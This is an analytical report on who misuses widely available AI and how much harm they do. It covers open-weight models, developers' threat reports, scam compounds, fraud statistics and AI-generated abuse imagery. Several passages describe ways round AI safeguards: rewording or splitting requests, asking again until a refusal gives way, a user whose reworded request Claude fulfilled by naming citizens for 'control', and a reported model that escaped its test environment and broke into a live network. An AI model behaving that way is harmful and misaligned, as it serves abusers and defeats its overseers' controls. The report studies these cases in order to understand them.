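# Who Is Likely to Misuse Widely Available AI, and How Much Harm They Are Likely to Do

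## What counts as misuse of AI, and what would small or large harm mean?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system, by a person or organisation, in a way that wrongs or injures others. Scammers use AI to clone the voices of their victims' relatives, hackers use it to write malicious code, and abusers use it to make fake sexual pictures of people they know. Governments also worry that someone will use it to build a biological weapon. Companies can misuse AI too, by profiting from an AI product they know is harmful.

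The current debate goes back to a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published its conclusions a year later in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. They also expected some attacks that would be impractical for humans alone, and thought attacks in general would become more effective and harder to trace. They left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. Eight years later, Bengio, Clare and a large international team of colleagues (2026) surveyed the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026* and still could not say whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in cyberattacks.

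Brundage and colleagues counted as malicious all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". That definition covers a blackmailer or a terrorist, but it fits badly with a company whose managers want revenue and accept that people will be injured. Misuse here therefore requires only that the use be deliberate, even if nobody wishes for the harm. The drawback of this wider definition is that it includes disputed cases. Corporate misuse, meaning a company's use or sale of AI in a way that harms others, can be legal, and people will disagree about whether some of it wrongs anyone.

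Harm involving AI counts as misuse only if a person chose the harmful use, which excludes accidents and damage an AI system does on its own. An impostor who clones an executive's voice and talks an employee into a bank transfer is misusing AI. If a nurse asks a chatbot an honest question and it returns the wrong dose, that is an accident. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which an AI system did damage on its own. A model found previously unknown software flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Some cases are harder to classify. Someone who tells an AI agent to get a file by any means, and does not ask how, falls somewhere between misuse and damage the system does on its own.

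### Uplift

Fraud and bomb-making are both much older than chatbots, so a crime that involves AI is not necessarily a crime that AI made possible. Researchers use the word uplift for the difference. It is the extra harm an actor can do with AI compared with what the same actor could do without it:

uplift = harm with AI − harm with the best alternative

Most of the argument is about what the person would have used without the AI. A chatbot that repeats a library book adds nothing for someone who would have read the book, but it may add a good deal for someone who would never have found it. The alternative could also be a search engine or a hired expert. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers stop referring loosely to "human uplift studies" and state which AI system they tested, on which people, for which outcome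 and compared with what. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) similarly argues that the concept of uplift is clear only once someone specifies the attacker's motives and resources, for instance a lone person with little skill who wants to cause a public disturbance.

Suppose a fraudster who can write well only in English steals $10,000 a month by posing as a bank. With a chatbot he can write in ten languages, and he steals $60,000 a month. The uplift is less than the $50,000 increase, because he could have used a free translation website instead. Wary readers would have noticed the stiff writing, but suppose he would still have stolen $40,000. The uplift is then $20,000. If he has the money and contacts to hire fluent accomplices, with whom he would have stolen $55,000, the uplift is $5,000. The software and the crime are the same in both cases, but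 the uplift differs by a factor of four because the criminal's other options differ.

The example is too simple in two ways. The translation website runs on AI, so the baseline already includes AI. Laboratory studies have the same problem. They usually compare people who have an AI system with a control group that has only basic internet access, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now show AI output to the control group too. In practice, researchers often end up measuring what a new model adds to last year's tools. The example also covers only one man. Some people who would never have tried fraud will now start, and everything they steal is uplift. But some of the man's new victims in Portugal would have lost the money to a Portuguese fraudster anyway.

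Evidence about misuse therefore varies in strength. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, ask first whether a system can do a harmful task at all, then how well it performs compared with other methods and with humans, and finally whether anyone actually uses it that way. A frightening demonstration shows only that the system can do the task. Real cases show that people use it for harm, but the record is incomplete because criminals hide and AI developers' threat reports cover only the misuse the developers notice.

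### How capability spreads

Uplift also changes as models change. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its developer usually runs it on computers the developer controls and lets customers use it through a website or a programming interface. This allows the developer to apply safeguards, which are measures to limit harmful use. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers automatically, ban accounts, and reserve the strongest versions for vetted customers. But Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

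After that, the capability spreads as rival developers catch up and some of them publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented machines, and modify it. Filters, monitoring and account bans depend on control over access, so nobody can enforce them on a downloaded copy. A modest amount of further training can remove the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, encountered very few refusals when it tested open-weight models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

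Similar performance also becomes cheaper over time. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier, in November 2025. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The best current estimates are that open-weight models lag closed ones by three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before, and it grows by a day every day until the next open release reduces it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of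 four months for the first part of 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, a committed advocate of open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are slightly higher for hacking, the skill that matters most to several kinds of criminal. AISI estimated four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index and found a lag at the upper end of AISI's July range. But *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, placed that model about six months behind in general and four months behind on cyber, so the exact ranking of skills should not carry much weight. All these estimates may also understate the lag. *How far behind are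 open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because developers tune their models to the public ones. Every estimate also counts from a closed model's public release, and its developer may have had the capability in-house for some time before that.

The abilities that count as "widely available" therefore change over time. Even if open models stay equally far behind the frontier, the danger can grow because the frontier keeps advancing. In December 2026 AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap in cyber abilities had broadly held, while an open-weight model had for the first time matched a frontier model of June 2026 on three simulated networks. Anyone could download this level of ability in November, whereas in June a closed developer could still monitor its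 use. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year or less. A study of what criminals managed with the models of 2024 therefore describes much less capable models than those now widely available. AISI treats the lag as a few months in which defenders can use the best models to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards.

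### Small and large harm

People who argue about the dangers of AI often mean very different things by "serious harm". The bands below are a convention for classifying single events by deaths and financial cost. If an event's deaths and cost fall in different bands, the higher band applies. For example, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but the clean-up cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the attack counts as moderate rather than small.

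| Band | Deaths | Damage | Reference event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 10 | Under $100 million | Westminster Bridge attack, London, 2017: five victims killed |
| Moderate | Up to 1,000 | Up to $10 billion | Oklahoma City bombing, 1995: 168 killed |
| Large | Over 1,000 | Over $10 billion | Attacks of 11 September 2001: almost 3,000 killed |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | No separate threshold | COVID-19 pandemic: over 7 million reported deaths |

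No lone attacker or terrorist group has ever caused harm close to the last band, so its reference event is a pandemic. Harm classed as "small" can still be severe for the victim. It includes a murder, and also the injury to a schoolgirl whose classmates share fake nude pictures of her, which can't be measured in deaths or money.

Much of the harm from AI is diffuse, meaning that it consists of many separate injuries added up over a year. A million thefts of $10,000 each come to $10 billion, the ceiling of the moderate band, though each theft is far below the ceiling of the small band. Similarly, car crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, mostly one or two at a time. That is about thirteen times the toll of 11 September, but the political response to each has not been proportional to the deaths. Yearly totals and single events therefore need separate accounts, even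 when the sums match.

The harm from single events may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most events do little harm but rare ones do so much that they can dominate the total. If so, we can learn little about the average from a long run of minor incidents, and any estimate of expected harm has to include attacks that have not happened yet.

### The view in four claims

One view of all this holds that widely available AI will do mostly small to moderate harm, and that the harm will cause political trouble without changing where AI is going. It contains four claims:

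1. Most of those who misuse AI are people and companies that would have done similar harm without it, such as fraudsters, extortionists and hackers. Lone attackers and terrorists make up a small minority.
2. Nearly every single event stays in the small or moderate band, even if the diffuse harm adds up to a great deal.
3. Incidents bring a political reaction, in the form of hearings, lawsuits and new rules on who may use AI and who pays for the damage.
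4. The reaction does not alter the course of AI development, meaning the pace at which frontier capability, investment and deployment grow.

Each claim can be false while the others are true. If attacks that killed thousands became common, the claim about size would be false, but governments might still let development continue at the same speed. A handful of deaths could lead to stricter laws than a billion dollars of fraud, depending on who died and when. Even if the claim about size is true, it could be falsely reassuring, because when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail, one rare exception may do more harm than all the other events combined.

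In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) leans towards seeing the harm as manageable, though he signals some doubt in the title. After a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026, he read the strain on emergency responders as a sign of "the system working". Booz Allen disputes his view, arguing that AI has already moved from assisting hackers to carrying out whole attacks. Bengio and colleagues give another reason for caution, since several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

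## Who has been caught misusing AI so far?

Most of the public evidence about who misuses AI comes from the companies that sell it. The developer of a closed model can examine suspicious accounts and publish what it finds. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024, and Google and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also publish them. An investigation may start with a request flagged by an automatic filter or a tip from journalists or another AI company. Investigators then look for related accounts, try to work out who is behind them, ban the accounts, and pass the details to other companies and the authorities.

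Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, covert propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and the illicit copying of Claude's abilities by rival developers. Nearly all the users worked with Anthropic's ordinary models. Only one case, which concerned copying, involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The table gives an example from the report of each main type of actor.

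| Actor | Example | What they wanted | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked groups | Russian-speaking hackers whose methods match a known espionage group | Secrets of Ukrainian and European governments, and drone technology | Copied mail from at least eight organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Profit-seeking criminals | Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Customer data to sell or hold to ransom | Broke into a string of companies, sometimes within hours |
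| Hacktivists | One French-speaking person | Private data on people tied to European political parties | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and put a searchable database of names online |
| Commercial spyware vendors | A suspected Israeli-Singaporean intelligence firm | Software that sorts social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and politics | Reached the pilot stage before the ban |
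| Freelancers | A small Russian team | A swarm of attack drones | Tested software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware |
| Armed groups | A cell in northern Yemen | Guided rockets and long-range missiles | Fired a test rocket, apparently without success |
| Working scientists | Researchers at state-linked laboratories | Help with research on dangerous viruses and toxins | Ranged from blocked requests to a complete grant application |

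The scientists may not belong in the table, because Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, and the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

The hackers did damage, but most of the propagandists whom Anthropic banned never found an audience. AI makes propaganda easier to write, but someone still has to get people to read it. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and few real people responded. A Russian operative in the Central African Republic reached more people by broadcasting material every day on a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes AI-written posts that drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were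 more popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank that had a copied library of academic work and, apparently, few readers.

### Two weapons projects

The cell in northern Yemen had three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members already had hardware and some expertise. They used Claude in place of software engineers to write the programs that steer a weapon in flight. They ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to check the code.

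Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. The members hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. They eventually fired a guided rocket in a field test, and within hours they asked Claude to help work out why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon, but they had already built simulation tools that run offline and would keep working after a ban. Anthropic does not name an organisation behind the cell. The Houthi movement controls much of northern Yemen, but calling the cell an armed group is an inference from its location and what it was building.

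The Russian drone team seems to have been a group of freelancers who took both civilian and military work. Anthropic traced nine accounts to them, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs. In mid-May 2026 the team began developing software for a swarm of small drones that fly into their targets and explode. The design let the drones select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine, sorting what it showed into "enemy" and "friendly", and used a point in the Donetsk region for its demonstration strikes. Its members claimed to be funded by Russia's Ministry of Defence and other state bodies. Anthropic could not verify this and judged that they were not a state entity, though they had ties to a regional university.

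Neither project is publicly known to have hurt anyone. Claude did engineering work for both, so how much it helped depends on how easily they could have found engineers elsewhere. The Russian team had university connections and could probably have recruited some. The Yemeni cell, which was further from a modern arms industry, may have had more trouble. If so, AI made more of a difference to the Yemeni cell.

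### Why so many of them work for states

People who work for governments take up much more of these reports than the lone attackers and terrorists the public tends to worry about most. Anthropic's report has 32 numbered cases, not counting those about biology or the copying of models. By a rough count, at least 17 involve a government body, state media, or people working for a state's security services or arms industry. None involves a lone person planning an attack, and only the Yemeni cell looks like an armed group.

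Much of what the states' employees and contractors do with AI is office work. A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups once needed many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month, on targets from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. A local Chinese state security bureau wrote its staff a manual on using AI for surveillance. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the check for a court order removed from the part that compiles files on individuals. Counting deaths and financial losses is a poor way to measure the harm such a system does.

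The way developers search explains some of the imbalance. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so users there break its rules just by using it. Its staff also went through 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, looking for biological research, and found about 35 projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report mentions no similar search for people planning violence, and violent extremism is not one of its seven areas. Long operations are also easier to spot, because a propaganda office that reuses the same instructions hundreds of times leaves a pattern, while someone who asks a chatbot a few questions before an attack may leave almost no trace. These reports therefore don't show that lone attackers rarely use AI.

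The state cases support the claim that most misusers would have done similar harm without AI. In nearly all of Anthropic's surveillance cases, the operators watched the same dissidents and emigrants their governments had always watched. But the claim leaves out government employees and their contractors.

### Old methods or new abilities?

The two companies describe the effect of AI on attackers quite differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reviewed more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted since February 2024. OpenAI concluded that they were adding AI to their existing methods, and found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive abilities. One Chinese-language group mainly wanted to save time on debugging and on phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Eleven months later,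 Anthropic wrote that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". A hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy had each attacked many victims, in campaigns that Anthropic judged would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Google's regular updates suggest that part of the difference is due to timing. In February 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described attackers who used AI to become more productive. By May, Google was writing of "industrial-scale" use. In September it described a move from asking chatbots for advice to running AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. CyberInsider highlighted one case from that update, in which a criminal built and launched a large password theft in under six hours. Google also came close to Anthropic's view that month, as Townsend reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced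 Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). This agreement makes the view somewhat more credible because Google draws on different evidence. Its security firm, Mandiant, investigates break-ins from the victims' side, whichever model the attacker used. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also dates the shift to agents to 2026.

But the companies already disagreed in the autumn of 2025. In November, a month after OpenAI's report, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to work faster, but were also deploying new kinds of malware that used AI while running. The same month, Anthropic described a Chinese state-backed campaign against about 30 companies. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, and the attackers succeeded in a few cases.

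The companies were probably looking at different behaviour. The hackers in OpenAI's cases asked ChatGPT for pieces of code, which they seem to have assembled and used elsewhere. Many of the hackers in Anthropic's cases had Claude carry out the break-in.

OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they could not have found in public sources, while Anthropic looked at how much faster, wider and deeper the attacks went. A model that gives attackers nothing new can still add a great deal by Anthropic's measure. Anthropic writes that the attacks were of familiar kinds, using stolen passwords and unpatched software, and that AI had changed the resources they required.

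OpenAI's 2025 assessment of propaganda still held a year later. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. It found that both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", as Antoniuk quotes it in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI put the Russian operation in the fifth of six categories of reach, the highest it had given any operation it had disrupted. However, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, did much of the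 published research themselves. ChatGPT did help with some forged documents and scripts for fake recordings, and at least some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

The evidence on hacking now gives more support to Anthropic's position, though some of its cases don't fully support its claim about skill. Two members of a Chinese group that used Claude to search for unknown software flaws were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company. Their case shows that a few trained people can now do the work of a larger team, not that a novice can do the work of an expert. The ShinyHunters affiliates are better evidence for the claim, because they often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI.

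States also have advantages besides skill. A Chinese operator who used Claude to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could pressure those relatives. A hacktivist could have used the same model to write the same messages in Arabic, but would have had no means of threatening the relatives.

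### What the reports miss

Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical. A report that selects cases this way will include a missile project but probably leave out another clumsy romance scam. The table above therefore shows the range of people who misuse AI, but not how common each type is.

The companies also cannot track an operation once the text or code leaves their systems. OpenAI estimated that one Cambodian scam network took in thousands of dollars a day, but the figure came from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. Anthropic found that a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics had recorded millions of views and other engagement for one official's account, but those numbers came from the operators' own software. People who sell propaganda or have to justify their budget to a superior have good reason to exaggerate.

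Use of open-weight models is a larger gap in the evidence. OpenAI describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider effort used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the operators ran themselves. OpenAI learned of it only because this one user asked ChatGPT for help.

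The Malian surveillance system also runs entirely on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the system. Another operator ran a service that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it, and used a rival's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The reports include only people who used a closed model for at least part of the work, so anyone who used only open-weight models is missing from them.

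Finally, the companies have an interest in looking good. A long list of bans makes a developer seem vigilant, and a story about a model doing the work of a whole team also advertises the model. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that developers should reserve the strongest biological abilities for vetted users, which fits restrictions it had already introduced. Anthropic's section on copying accuses seven of its competitors. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says that attackers are turning to autonomous attacks and promotes the company's own defensive product on the same page. OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. Outsiders can't check such figures because the conversations are private.

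Still, the reports contain admissions that a purely promotional document would leave out. In one case, Claude refused to help a Chinese user write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, then complied after the user reworded the request, and produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Outsiders have also confirmed some findings. Microsoft had already described the Russian hackers' method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, and journalists had exposed the surveillance vendor's product in 2023. The companies' estimates of how much difference AI made have less support. Anthropic says it tries to measure uplift, but it relies on its investigators' judgement of what an attack would once have required. It has no comparison with what the same people could have done using another model.

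## How much harm do fraudsters, extortionists and image abusers do with AI?

AI developers favour unusual cases in their threat reports, so the reports omit most ordinary crime. Most people who misuse AI probably want a stranger's money or power over someone they know. The harm they do is mostly spread across many victims.

### A scam, step by step

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) described a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for its scam compounds. These are guarded sites where crime syndicates house their staff, many of whom they have trafficked and will not let leave. Members of the network posed as lovers, investment experts, betting companies and police officers collecting fines. They often mixed these roles, for example by using a dating profile to introduce a tip about gold trading. OpenAI investigated after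 a lead from WhatsApp and banned the network's accounts.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in the same kind of business, mostly trafficked workers but also managers and money launderers. The paper is about romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

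The scam begins with workers looking for victims. They send texts that seem meant for someone else, or make contact through dating and social media profiles. AI can word each greeting differently and help choose targets. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a network, very likely Nigerian, that asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertising. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal used Claude to turn stolen browsing data into profiles of possible victims. But sending texts in bulk already took little work, so AI probably saves little labour at this stage.

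AI saves much more work in the long conversation that follows. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked only on making contact and winning trust, mostly by typing from scripts. Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. A worker pastes in the victim's latest messages and gets back a reply in fluent Portuguese or Arabic. The Poipet network also used ChatGPT to write and translate its chats. Another Cambodian network filled WhatsApp groups with half a dozen invented investors, so that any real person who joined saw an eager group discussing its investments. The network had ChatGPT translate the investors' whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

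If the victim wants a video call, a worker can use face-swapping software to appear as the person in the profile, usually only for a moment. AI also makes false documents easy to produce. The Poipet network generated pictures of passports, legal notices and share certificates, and a trading screen for a nonexistent exchange. Fakes like these cost little even before AI. A trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of a fake investment site, with its source code, sold online for a little over $200.

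AI does much less of the work once the victim is ready to pay, because insiders consistently described the jobs at this stage as too important to leave to a machine. In the compounds, the worker who has won the victim's trust passes the conversation to a senior specialist, since one clumsy message could waste weeks of effort. The specialist shows the victim false profits, invents fees when they try to withdraw, and judges how hard to push. ChatGPT can write the demand for a fee, but someone still has to control the account that receives the payment and move the money through a chain of other accounts before a bank or the police can freeze it.

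Staffing also still depends mostly on people. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas, and to keep records of what workers owed in debts and disciplinary fines. But it relied on guards and debts to keep workers in Poipet, and some of its conversations with ChatGPT mentioned detention and attempts to escape.

By 2025, the syndicates had not automated the whole scam because, according to insiders, trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI model to hold the conversations. This may no longer be true, since the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly.

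### What victims report losing

The newest official figures for the United States are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
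|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | $122 million | $3 million | 2.4% |
| All crimes, including those not listed | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

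Investment fraud made up about 70% of the AI-related losses. People over 60 made 14% of the AI-related complaints but lost 39% of the money, an average of about $112,000 each.

Voice cloning is widely publicized but accounts for a small part of the reported losses. A caller uses software to copy someone's voice from a recording, then pretends to be, for example, a grandson who has crashed a car and needs bail. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to such "distress" calls in 2025. Criminals also clone executives' voices to request bank transfers, but all AI-related losses from business email compromise, with or without a cloned voice, came to only about $30 million.

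These figures are a poor guide to how much fraud involves AI. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI, and victims who never suspected that ChatGPT wrote the messages they received will not mention it. All 34 of Gressel's insiders used ChatGPT at work, yet only 2% of the money reported lost to romance fraud is in complaints counted as AI-related. The true share must be much higher. The FBI also thinks that many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI was involved.

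The count can also be too high. Someone who sells shares in a fake AI company or a nonexistent trading robot may never use AI, but victims will mention it in their complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has sued several companies for false promises of this kind, according to its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Nobody has published how many of the 22,364 complaints are about fraud committed with AI and how many are about fraud that only advertises it. Including the second kind may be one reason the AI-related share is so much higher for investment fraud than for other crimes.

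Most fraud victims also never complain. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Consumers reported losing over $12 billion in 2024, but the agency estimates that the real cost could have been as high as $195.9 billion. For 2025, the Consumer Federation of America put the cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion and the AI-enabled part at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The $6.3 billion is roughly seven times the FBI's $893 million, just as the $148.2 billion is roughly seven times the FBI's overall total, so it has the same flaw as the FBI's count.

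Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not measure uplift.

### Cheaper crime or more victims?

One view is that AI mostly replaces labour in frauds that would have happened anyway. Most of the scammers OpenAI caught in 2025 kept to their old methods, as the hackers had. The loss figures also fit this view. Losses reported to the FBI more than doubled from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. They then took three years to double again, so reported losses grew faster before these tools spread than they have since. The FTC's totals follow a similar path, but they are not independent evidence because they include complaints from the FBI. The FTC attributes much of the rise to more people losing $100,000 or more.

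Even if AI had caused all of the growth in reported losses since 2022, it would account for about half of the 2025 total. The real share is probably far lower, since fraud was already rising steeply. It could exceed half only if fraud would otherwise have shrunk, for example because police were closing scam compounds.

But saving labour can also lead to more victims. Suppose AI lets each worker in a compound handle twice as many conversations. The syndicate could dismiss half its chat staff, which would do no extra harm to the public and might mean fewer trafficked workers. Or it could keep them all and approach twice as many people. That is profitable only if the senior specialists can handle the additional victims and the launderers can handle the additional money. As long as people do those two jobs, their capacity limits how much a syndicate can grow by automating the chat.

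Cheaper conversation also makes more people worth scamming. At present, workers drop targets who have little money, reply slowly or seem doubtful, because weeks of attention would cost more than the likely takings. If a conversation costs almost nothing, syndicates have less reason to drop anyone, and they would start targeting people who were too poor or spoke too rare a language to be worth a scammer's time. Even a great many such victims would add little to total losses, so the increase could be hard to see in dollar figures.

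AI may also bring in new scammers. Anthropic found a Telegram bot that was marketed to romance scammers, offered Claude to write emotionally intelligent replies, and had more than 10,000 users a month. Someone working alone can now produce the fluent, flattering messages that scam compounds produce with scripts and training. We don't know how many of the bot's users were new to fraud or how many succeeded.

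Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI is better than people at winning trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged texts with two partners, believing both were human. One was an AI that posed as a person, making typing errors and waiting a few minutes before answering. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

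This was a small test, and the percentages represent ten people and four. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so they were probably much worse at the job than a scammer with months of practice. The two sides also recommended different apps. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, unlike a stranger who gets a wrong-number text. The experiment is good evidence that an AI model of early 2025 could already do a beginner's trust-building work, but weak evidence that a syndicate would more than double its takings by switching to AI.

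The evidence on fraud up to 2025 suggests that AI mostly replaced human labour, though it also led to an unknown number of additional victims. That could change quickly if AI becomes cheaper than forced labour or if syndicates begin to trust it with the final stage of a scam. Nothing in the Poipet case, from 2026, suggests that either had happened. The harm in that case appears serious but ordinary for a scam network. The operation may have reached hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

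### Faked sexual images

The case that AI leads to new victims is much stronger for faked sexual images, often called sexual deepfakes. People may make them to get money, to humiliate a classmate or former partner, or to have sexual material for themselves.

The best figures are on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed from the internet, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images.

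The more than 250-fold rise in videos exaggerates the overall growth because it starts from almost nothing. Images and videos together rose by only 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third as the number of videos rose. AI material is also still a small part of the whole, with realistic AI material appearing in fewer than one in 600 reports. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of child abuse imagery of every kind in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Realistic AI material appeared in 491 reports, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

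None of these numbers is a count of victims. Some creators make large sets of pictures of one child, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and a picture can also show a child who does not exist. Report Remove, a British service through which under-18s can ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down, gives a better sign of how many real children are affected. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which children believed the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the images may come from ordinary editing software. By the end of June the IWF had acted on 268 reports that involved confirmed abuse material and suspected fakery, according to ESCB, a British child-safeguarding body. Many children will not know the service exists or will be too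 ashamed to use it, so the true number is surely higher.

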